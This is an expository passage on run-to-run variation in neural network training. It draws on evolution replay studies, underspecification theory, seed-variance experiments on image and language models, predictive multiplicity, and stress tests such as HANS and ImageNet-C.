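Some biologists and computer scientists replay the evolution of small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The closest precedent for seed experiments on neural networks is a 1998 study of this kind, *Replaying the Tape*, in which Taylor and Hallam ran the Cosmos system 19 times and changed only the random seed. Each run began with 64 programs of the same kind on a grid, allowed at most 800 programs at once, and lasted 300,000 time steps.

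They compared every pair of runs on measures such as how long the programs were, how quickly they copied themselves and how many types existed. Some measures hardly varied. On the rest, a run differed significantly from roughly a third to a half of the other runs, although this estimate is loose because many differences disappeared under a stricter test.

They used this to derive a rule for the number of runs. If a new run has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the first, the chance that n new runs all match it is at most (2/3)ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 8, so an experimenter needs nine runs, including the original. The number of runs needed depends on the two-thirds figure. If only one run in ten turned out differently, the same calculation would require 29 new runs instead of eight.

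Taylor and Hallam also compared how much each measure changed from one sample point to the next, and found almost no significant differences between the runs. They suggest that the runs all behave in the same general way, and that small differences add up until the end states differ. With only ten sample points per run, though, their test could have missed modest differences in behaviour.

### From populations to training runs

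Each biological design has a counterpart in training.

| Biological design | Training design | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Identical populations in identical conditions | One recipe, many seeds | How much the outcome varies |
| Populations restarted from frozen samples of different ages | Several continuations from each of several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | When an outcome became likely |
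| Populations with different pasts in one new environment | Several pretrained models, each fine-tuned with several seeds | How much the earlier stage still affects the result |

Experiments that vary only the fine-tuning seed start every run from the same pretrained model, the equivalent of a single founder, so they can measure the effects of chance but not of history. Applying Travisano's design would require several pretrained models and several fine-tuning runs of each.

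The comparison with neural network training is imperfect because gradient descent changes one set of weights, while a flask holds hundreds of millions of competing cells. In the citrate population, three lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the trait appeared, and Blount found that they differed in how readily they could produce it. A biologist who restarts the experiment from one thawed clone therefore loses the other lineages. A checkpoint from an ordinary training run contains the whole model, and the run has no minority lineage that could take over later.

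New variation also arises differently in evolution and in training. Mutations occur whether or not they help, and a useful one may take thousands of generations to appear. Gradient descent computes which direction lowers the loss and adjusts all the weights at once, so a single rare accident is a poor explanation for why a network learns something late. The citrate experiment is a closer parallel to training in how later changes depend on earlier ones. An early mutation can make a later one useful or harmful, and the gradient likewise depends on the weights that earlier steps produced.

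The bacteria changed their own environment by leaking acetate, which later mutants fed on. Training a network on a fixed set of images does not change the images. An agent that learns by trial and error is more like the bacteria, since its actions determine what it sees next.

On deterministic hardware, a developer can restart a training run from a saved point and repeat it exactly, provided they saved the weights, the state of the random number generator, the position in the data and any running averages that the update rule uses. Blount could thaw the same clone repeatedly but could not make the same mutations happen again, so he had to infer what mattered from how often the trait returned.

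## Theory: why one training recipe can have many solutions

Neural networks trained with the same recipe can diverge because the training data may not contain enough information to pick out one solution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this condition.

Let P be the source of the training data. The risk of a model f is its average loss on examples from P:

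R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is the correct output and ℓ is the loss on one example. A recipe is underspecified if it could return many different models whose risks are all close to the lowest achievable. D'Amour and colleagues call this set of models F\*. They set no threshold for "close", so the experimenter must choose one. A recipe is not underspecified if its architecture can express many equally good functions but training always ends at the same one.

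Underspecification produces defects that vary from run to run, and D'Amour and colleagues looked for such defects in image, medical and language models. A different, more familiar fault occurs when the wrong rule scores best on the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and changing the seed would not have helped.

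Statisticians have long known that many models can fit the same data about equally well. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) credits Leo Breiman (2001) with pointing out that an explanation drawn from one of these models may therefore not hold for the others.

### Two weights and one constraint

A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Let the model be

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

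and suppose that in every training example the two inputs are equal, x₁ = x₂ = t, and the target is t as well. The model then outputs (w₁ + w₂)t, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. F\* is a whole line of solutions.

The loss ½((w₁ + w₂)t − t)² has the same slope, t²(w₁ + w₂ − 1), with respect to each weight. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes.

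Take t = 1 and a step size of 0.1. A run that starts at (0.4, 0) moves to (0.46, 0.06) after one step and ends at (0.7, 0.3). A run that starts at (0, 0.5) ends at (0.25, 0.75). Both give the right answer on every input of the kind they trained on. On the input (1, −1), the first run predicts 0.4 and the second predicts −0.5.

The right answer is 1 if the task was to copy the first input and −1 if it was to copy the second. As with the red circles and blue squares, more examples of the same kind would not show which task was intended. Reordering the examples does not change the difference between the weights either, so the outcome depends on an initial condition and is not path-dependent in Desjardins's sense. If the recipe draws both starting weights independently with standard deviation σ, the predictions on (1, −1) have a standard deviation of √2·σ across seeds, however long training lasts.

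### Weight decay removes the difference

Many recipes include weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In this example, it adds (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, which shrinks both weights slightly at each step and multiplies their difference by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, that factor is 0.999. A starting difference of 0.4 falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 steps and to 0.003 after 5,000. Both runs end near (0.4975, 0.4975) and predict almost exactly 0 on (1, −1).

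With this small change to the recipe, the outcome no longer depends on the seed. The change also introduces a slight error on ordinary inputs, where the model now outputs 0.995 instead of 1. The answer that the runs agree on is wrong for both of the tasks just described, so agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a model learned the intended rule.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a review of the field by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), describes how training with very weak weight decay and unlimited time generally first minimises the loss, then finds the smallest weights that keep it at that minimum. This removes contingency only if one solution has smaller weights than the rest. The earlier one-weight loss, (w² − 1)²/4, has solutions at 1 and −1, which are the same size. Weight decay moves both slightly towards zero, and the starting weight still determines which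 one a run reaches.

### An epidemic with two unknowns

D'Amour and colleagues give a more practical example, a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D

where N is the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease, β the transmission rate and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Early case counts therefore reveal β − 1/D but neither β nor D separately.

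Growth of 10% a day fits both D = 2 with β = 0.6 and D = 20 with β = 0.15. The peak depends on the product R = βD, which is 1.2 in the first case and 3 in the second. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. In a city of a million people, about 15,000 would be infected at once in the first case and about 300,000 in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so a wrong model of the disease could not explain any errors in the forecasts. They fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent. Two fits that matched the early data equally well forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. Changing only the starting value of D produced a wide range of forecasts. Epidemiologists use other evidence to constrain the parameters, such as measurements of the virus in patients for D and surveys of how often people meet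 for β.

### Equal error and different weak points

Another of their examples is closer to a neural network. A random-feature model has one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output weights. When there are more neurons than training examples, many settings of the output weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the smallest of them, so all the variation between runs comes from the random hidden layer.

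D'Amour and colleagues analysed this model in the limit where the numbers of neurons, examples and input dimensions all grow in fixed proportion. In this limit, models with different random hidden layers have the same error on ordinary test data, but their predictions are nearly as unrelated as that shared error allows. For any one model, some small constant shift of the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly affects a model with a different random hidden layer. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs matched the calculation.

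The proof assumes that the inputs are random and spread evenly over a sphere, that the rule to be learned is linear, and that the hidden layer is not trained. The shift is also a worst case, chosen with full knowledge of the model. The result shows that runs with equal scores can have different weaknesses, but a natural change in the data may not expose any of them.

### When the training data are enough

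In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove that a rule that depends on only a few features of the input generalizes to new data if the training and test data overlap sufficiently on both the features that matter and the features the learned rule uses. The test data can differ from the training data without limit on all other features.

This explains the failure in the earlier example of shape and colour. If shape matters but the network uses colour, the theorem requires overlap on shape and colour together. Circles and blue things both appear often in training, but blue circles never do, so the condition fails. Adding some blue circles and red squares would help, but varying the background would not.

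### Very wide networks

Other theory predicts that runs should agree. One argument relies on averaging. Early in training, a network's behaviour depends on the quantity

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

which measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output on input x. Each neuron contributes a random amount to K, and in a very wide layer the randomness averages out. 

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that at infinite width K comes out the same for every seed.

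The outcome depends on how the recipe scales the weights as the network gets wider. Under one scaling, called lazy, each weight barely moves and K stays fixed throughout training. The hidden layers then learn nothing, so this limit describes real networks poorly. The network's random starting output can also carry over into its final predictions. Under the other scaling, called rich, the starting output shrinks to zero as width grows, and the hidden layers do learn. Individual neurons still differ between seeds, but the population as a whole develops the same way.

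Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested the rich scaling on real tasks, mostly training each network on data it had not seen before. On a set of five million small images, networks only 128 channels wide behaved much like wider ones, even in their predictions on individual test images. Reaching this similarity took a width of about 512 on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, and about 4,000 for a language model trained on Wikipedia text. The variance due to the starting weights fell in inverse proportion to width, so making a network four times as wide roughly halves the typical difference between seeds.

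The agreement weakened on harder tasks and later in training. When Vyas and colleagues reused the same data many times, training performance no longer converged at any width they tried, although test performance did. Depth can also counteract averaging. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) that learning can reduce the variation between seeds in two-layer networks, but that variation in K can accumulate across layers in deeper ones.

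Averaging over neurons also doesn't remove the effect of data order. And Vyas and colleagues compared predictions on ordinary held-out data, where underspecified models are expected to agree anyway.

The random-feature result is consistent with this because it applies to a different limit. In the averaging argument, the width grows while the amount of data stays fixed. D'Amour and colleagues let both grow together, so the network never becomes wide relative to its data. Simon and colleagues note that in practice, network width is much smaller than dataset size.

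### The implicit bias of gradient descent

Gradient descent can also favour some solutions without an explicit penalty. In the two-weight example, a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), the smallest solution, even without weight decay. Researchers call this an implicit bias.

In classification, the bias can even overcome a difference in starting weights. Suppose the two-weight model has to label (1, 1) as positive and (−1, −1) as negative, using the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−(w₁+w₂)). This loss never reaches zero, so w₁ + w₂ keeps growing while w₁ − w₂ stays fixed and becomes small by comparison. The run from (0.4, 0) labels the input (1, −0.9) positive from the start. The run from (0, 0.5) labels it negative until w₁ + w₂ passes 9.5, which takes about 67,000 steps at a step size of 0.1, and then labels it positive too. The two runs still disagree on (1, −1) however long they train,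 because the output there is w₁ − w₂.

When a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier's weights always tend towards the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes. Simon and colleagues report related results for some nonlinear networks. But these networks can have several such solutions, and which one training reaches may still depend on the starting weights.

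Simon and colleagues also describe a bias in the order of learning. Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them, tend to learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Exact solutions for these networks usually assume infinitely small training steps and carefully chosen starting weights, but nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first too. Small starting weights strengthen this tendency, so their size, which the recipe sets, can affect how much the particular random draw matters.

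### A proof that internal representations match

The strongest theoretical result for convergence comes from Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), who proved in *Neural Thermodynamics* that training favours matching representations in deep linear networks. A representation is the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for an input.

The same mechanism appears even in a network with one weight per layer, f(x) = w₂w₁x. If the target is x plus random noise, every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 minimises the loss, including (1, 1) and (4, 0.25), and all these pairs compute the same function. Under idealised training with infinitely small steps, w₁² − w₂² never changes, just as w₁ − w₂ never changed in the earlier example. The final weights would therefore depend partly on the initial weights.

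Real training takes steps of finite size on noisy batches. Ziyin and colleagues approximate its effect by adding a term to the loss:

L(θ) + (η/4) E‖g‖²

where g is the gradient on a batch. Even at the minimum of L, noise in the targets keeps g from being zero. The slope for w₁ is proportional to w₂ and the slope for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so the extra term is proportional to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). Training therefore drifts towards weights of equal size and loses the trace of the start.

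With many neurons per layer, the invertible transformations mentioned earlier for transformers apply here too, and can change the representation without changing the function. Suppose two inputs have the equally long representations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Doubling the first coordinate and halving the second makes one four times as long as the other, and no rotation or uniform rescaling can reverse that. Almost all global minima, the settings with the lowest possible loss, therefore have representations that differ by more than rotation and scale. Ziyin and colleagues proved that for any two networks at minima of the modified loss, every hidden layer of one equals every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks have different depths or one of them receives a linearly transformed version of the inputs.

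All these minima compute the same function, so the theorem concerns how a network computes an answer that the data already determine. It does not help with the two-weight example, where the data do not determine the function. The extra term there depends only on w₁ + w₂, so the difference between the runs remains.

The proof also assumes that the noise in the targets is independent of the inputs, that the step size is nonzero but close to zero, and that there is no weight decay. It describes the minima of the modified loss but does not prove that training reaches them. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) lists several conditions under which the result fails, including when training stalls before reaching a minimum. With weight decay, the result fails if the two networks receive differently transformed inputs. Two networks trained with the same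 recipe but different seeds receive the same inputs, and in that case the paper's formula for weight decay alone still gives matching representations in corresponding layers.

Ziyin and colleagues tested the prediction by training two six-layer networks on handwritten digits, after scrambling the second network's images with a random matrix. The networks' layers matched almost perfectly, whether the networks were linear or used a smooth nonlinear function. Large image models showed clear but imperfect similarity. The theorem predicts a score of 1 on a common similarity scale, but Ziyin and Chuang cite a value of around 0.2 for real models. That value comes from work on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the empirical claim that the representations of large models are becoming alike. Simon and colleagues caution that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the similarity measure.

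## Retraining experiments: differences on ordinary test data

Theory explains why training runs that use the same recipe can differ, but only experiments can show how much they differ on test data from the same source as the training data. Researchers have retrained small image classifiers tens of thousands of times, but they have usually retrained language models only three to eight times.

### Lucky seeds

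In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Test accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Changing only the seed made a difference of up to 1.82 percentage points, and a gain of that size could get a new method published. Training 500 networks for longer barely reduced the spread. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. He also worried that researchers, who submit over 10,000 papers a year to the major computer vision conferences, were searching for lucky seeds without realising it.

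Jordan tested whether networks that do well on one set of test images also do well on another, as they should if some seeds really produce better networks. He trained a similar network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He split the 10,000 test images into halves and scored every network on both.

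After only four epochs, the two scores were clearly correlated, so some of these undertrained networks were better than others. After 64 epochs, the correlation had nearly disappeared. The network that scored best on the first half did no better than average on the second, and the top quarter beat the second-half average by only 0.02 points.

### Variance on a test set and on the whole distribution

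Jordan's explanation separates a network's error on one test set from its error on everything the data source could produce. Call these err_S(h) and err(h) for a network h, and let n be the number of test examples. Averaged over possible test sets, the variance across seeds is

Var(err_S) = (1 − 1/n) · Var(err) + (1/n) · E[ε(1 − ε)]

where ε is the fraction of runs that get a particular example wrong. Var(err) measures real differences in quality between runs. The other term comes from runs being lucky or unlucky on individual examples, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

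The formula follows from writing the test error as an average of n values, one per example, each 0 or 1. The variance of an average is the mean of all n² pairwise covariances. Of these, n pair an example with itself, and each contributes ε(1 − ε). The rest pair two different examples. If some seeds produce better networks, errors on different examples tend to occur together, and the average covariance between them is exactly Var(err).

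With 60,000 runs, Jordan could measure the error rate ε for every test image. If errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation of test accuracy after 64 epochs would be 0.145 percentage points, and it was actually 0.149. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If errors on the two were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did.

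The small remainder is the real variation in quality. The rounded figures give √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points, and Jordan's estimate is 0.033. After four epochs, the same calculation gives √(0.56² − 0.22²) ≈ 0.52 points. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and found a spread of 0.118 points on the test set but only 0.034 on the whole distribution. Much of Picard's spread probably also came from the test set's limited size, although Jordan did not test Picard's exact recipe.

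### Why calibrated runs must disagree

Jordan then asked why predictions on individual test images vary so much between runs if overall quality does not. His answer uses calibration, a property he credits to Jiang and colleagues (2021). If a training recipe is calibrated, then among the images that 70% of runs label "cat", 70% really are cats. Repeated runs of ordinary neural networks approximately satisfy this condition.

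If 100 such images show 70 cats and 30 dogs, and the other 30% of runs label each image "dog", then an average run mislabels 30% of the cats (21 images) and 70% of the dogs (another 21), making 42 errors. Two randomly chosen runs give different labels to an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so they also disagree on 42 images on average.

The same holds for any fraction q of runs that choose a label. With two classes, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both the average of 2q(1 − q). The two rates are also equal with more than two classes, so a calibrated recipe that makes errors must produce runs that disagree.

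In two experiments, pairs of networks disagreed about as often as the individual networks made errors. Jordan's networks had an error rate of 5.6% after 64 epochs, and pairs trained for 128 epochs disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers disagreed at a rate close to their error rate of about 10%.

Calibration also predicts the spread of test scores. For two classes, the variance of one example's error is q(1 − q), half of its contribution to the error rate. If real quality hardly varies, this gives

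Var(err_S) ≈ err/(2n)

With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation should be about 0.22 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in spread between these tasks.

The proof does not explain why neural networks are calibrated, and other models may not be. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularized linear model, whose loss has only one minimum, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points. Such a model makes nearly the same mistakes each time, so its runs can agree on a wrong answer.

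### BERT-Large, where the seed matters

Some training recipes do produce better models with some seeds than with others. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, using only 3,668 training examples.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation on the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
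| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The variance in real quality was about 100 times as large for BERT-Large as for BERT-Base, and BERT-Large's test accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. Earlier researchers had recommended fine-tuning several times and keeping the run that scored best on a validation set, a separate set of examples used for choosing between models. This works for BERT-Large because a good score partly reflects a better model. For BERT-Base, the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points.

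All the runs of each model started from the same pretrained weights. Jordan cites earlier work that attributes the variation to unstable fine-tuning. That work suggests raising the step size gradually at the start and training for longer with smaller steps. His image classifiers also became less consistent when he doubled the step size from its best value. The spread of test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in real quality rose fivefold.

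### Equal accuracy and different decisions

Suppose a bank has two models that predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Out of the same 1,000 applicants, each model is wrong about 100, including 40 that both get wrong. Each model is then wrong about 60 people whom the other gets right, so the models make opposite predictions for 120 people even though they have the same accuracy. If the models differ only in their seed, whether each of those 120 people gets a loan depends on the seed.

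Breiman's warning about explanations also stems from the fact that many models can fit equally well. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His main example is choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many typically fit within 1% of the best one but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Rudin (2025) infers in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that fitting data this way cannot determine which model generated them.

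Breiman also did an early seed experiment. He trained a small neural network 100 times from new random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. His account is two sentences long, so it is more useful as a historical precedent than as a measurement.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study conflicting predictions rather than conflicting explanations. They compare the most accurate model with every model of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of these models. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change by switching to any one of them.

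Two models that give yes-or-no answers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model has error rate e, that limit is e + (e + ε), or 2e + ε. An example reaches it. Suppose 100 people fall into four equal groups according to whether they have feature 1, feature 2, both or neither, and the right answer is "yes" for people with exactly one feature. A linear classifier can get at most three groups right. Four classifiers do so, each failing on a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%, and ambiguity is 100%.

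Marx and colleagues then examined records of 5,380 criminal defendants, using linear models to predict who would be arrested again. The best model was wrong about a third of the time. When they allowed one percentage point more error, they found a model that changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of the defendants received conflicting predictions from some pair of models within that limit. Across eight such datasets, the share with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53%. It could also differ by race. In predictions of violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white defendants.

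Marx and colleagues obtained these figures by searching for every acceptable model, including models that normal training might never produce, so the figures do not measure variation between seeds. When they instead fitted 1,100 models with a standard method and varied its settings, ambiguity in the first dataset fell from 44% to 10%. Retraining shows how often rerunning a recipe changes a person's prediction, while the full search shows whether any acceptable model could change it. Even if a few runs give a person the same prediction, an equally good model might give a different one. This matters for whether the person can contest the decision, a legal and ethical question that belongs with audits.

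Models that make identical yes-or-no predictions can also differ in the probabilities they estimate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two such models that estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40%. A judge or doctor who sees the estimate could make a different decision depending on which model produced it.

### Loss in language-model training

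Recent work on language models also finds that average loss varies little between runs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Over five runs for each condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. The loss was about 3.6, according to the curve they fitted.

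If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. The lower result agrees with the earlier finding that any single source can produce nearly all the variation. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so this is weak evidence on its own.

Jordan's image experiments had shown the same effect with far more runs. After one epoch, varying a single source of randomness gave 25% to 40% less variance than varying all of them. After 64 epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for all sources. In his version of the one-weight experiment, the tiny change led to 5.14% disagreement after 128 epochs, almost the same as between different seeds.

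Other language-model studies report similarly small variation, although they measure different things. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on three separately sampled sets of text and found standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032, depending on the settings. This variation reflects differences in the training text as well as chance. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared loss curves throughout training. The average gap between two runs was 0.011 when only the starting weights differed and 0.016 when only the data order differed. These are training losses, so part of the second gap may come from the runs training on different text at each point in the comparison.

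Scores on specific abilities vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data order fixed, while the loss-based measure stayed relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that the average score over a set of tasks stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 across three seeds, but the score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. The paper's new training method appeared to harm grammar with one seed and improve it with another. Jordan's argument implies that a small benchmark would produce some of this spread even if the models were equally good.

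Researchers have little comparable data on the largest models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores over several complete training runs, and notes that measuring it at large scale is too expensive.

### What equal scores leave open

Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of several models trained with different seeds. Combining just three reduced the loss from about 3.6 to below 3.43, an improvement of roughly 20 times the standard deviation between single runs. This is the clearest sign that the runs had learned different things, since averaging identical models would change nothing. Each model made useful predictions that the others missed, even though their losses were nearly equal.

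Test accuracy is stable across training runs because differences on individual images mostly cancel out. Two of Jordan's fully trained networks typically disagree on about 500 of the 10,000 test images, but the number they get right usually differs by only about 20.

Disagreement also does not show that two networks follow different rules, since two networks that both recognise shapes by their outlines could still disagree about a blurred one. The shape and colour networks described earlier follow different rules but agree on every ordinary test image. Jordan's ImageNet networks differed more in real quality on images unlike the training data.

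## Retraining experiments: differences on unfamiliar data

Training runs that score almost the same on ordinary test data can score very differently on data from another source. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, the best-known demonstration, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

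### One hundred copies of BERT

The models learned natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The training pairs came from a large collection called MNLI. On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models chose the same label for 93.1% of the pairs.

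A model can do well on MNLI with the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. But a model that relies on word overlap will wrongly label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the models on HANS, a set of pairs in which such shortcuts are right half the time. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would also score 50%.

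The models differed most on the pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer:

| Type of pair | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase added | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause added | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

These pairs form one of six main categories in HANS, and results on the other five varied much less between models. In three of those, the shortcut gives the right answer, and every model scored at least 93%. In the remaining two, which test related shortcuts, the models consistently did badly, as they did on the passive sentences, scoring 1% to 14% on one and 3% to 24% on the other.

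Even the best models scored only modestly above chance on swapped subjects and objects, so none had reliably learned to tell who did what to whom. The training recipe led all of them to rely on shortcuts, to a degree that varied from run to run. Answering "entailment" less often in general would also have raised a model's score here, but it can't explain most of the spread, because every model still gave that answer on at least 93% of the overlapping pairs where it was correct.

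### Three checks for a real difference

D'Amour and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general protocol. The experimenter retrains a model several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirms that the resulting models score nearly the same on ordinary data. The experimenter then runs stress tests, such as testing the models on data from a new source, comparing their accuracy between subgroups, or changing one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. The protocol tends to underestimate how much the models can differ, because a few dozen runs will miss many of the models that the training procedure could produce.

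D'Amour and colleagues check three things before treating a spread of stress-test scores as a real difference between models. The first is the size of the spread, compared with the spread on ordinary data or with the gaps between different kinds of model.

Researchers also check whether ordinary test scores predict stress-test scores. If so, the runs that failed the stress test may have been slightly worse models, which a stricter definition of "equally good" would have excluded. The usual measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

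Chance alone produces some spread in the results, so researchers also look for a systematic pattern. One way is a permutation test, which shuffles the results many times and counts how often the shuffled results have a spread at least as large as the real one. The fraction of shuffles that do is the p-value.

### Corrupted photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from one pretrained checkpoint. The BiT runs used three ways of setting the new starting weights, so they differed in slightly more than the seed. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains digitally corrupted copies of the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which contains new photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard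 deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. The size of the test set can't account for this, because with 50,000 images and independent errors, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also did not clearly predict how accurate it would be on corrupted ones.

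The differences in accuracy on ObjectNet were small but probably real. Randomly scattered errors would rarely produce such a spread (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT), but they could easily produce the spread on ordinary images (p = 0.20 and 0.47). For BiT, accuracy on ordinary images partly predicted accuracy on ObjectNet (rank correlation 0.47). Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, although some increase is normal when models make many more errors.

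### Medical images

The same protocol gave one fairly clear and one doubtful result in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They scored each copy by AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one.

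AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that allowed for the smaller sample still found a difference in variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were calibrated almost identically on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differently on the new one, so the same predicted risk corresponded to a different actual risk depending on the copy.

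D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, trained with different random seeds, on patients with different skin types. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but much of this was consistent with sampling noise. Tests that shuffled the skin-type labels gave p-values of 0.29, 0.54, 0.03 and 0.42 for four skin types. If the seed made no special difference for any skin type, four independent tests would have about an 11% chance (1 − 0.97⁴) of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

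### Gender shortcuts

Their language experiments pass all three checks. They pretrained a large BERT model five times. For each task, they fine-tuned each of the five versions 20 times, giving 100 models. In one task, a model scores how similar two sentences are. To measure gender associations, they compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". They did this for many occupations. A model without a gender association for an occupation should give both comparisons the same score on average.

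They then correlated each model's gender associations with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Performance on the ordinary tasks was only weakly correlated with the strength of the association (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08).

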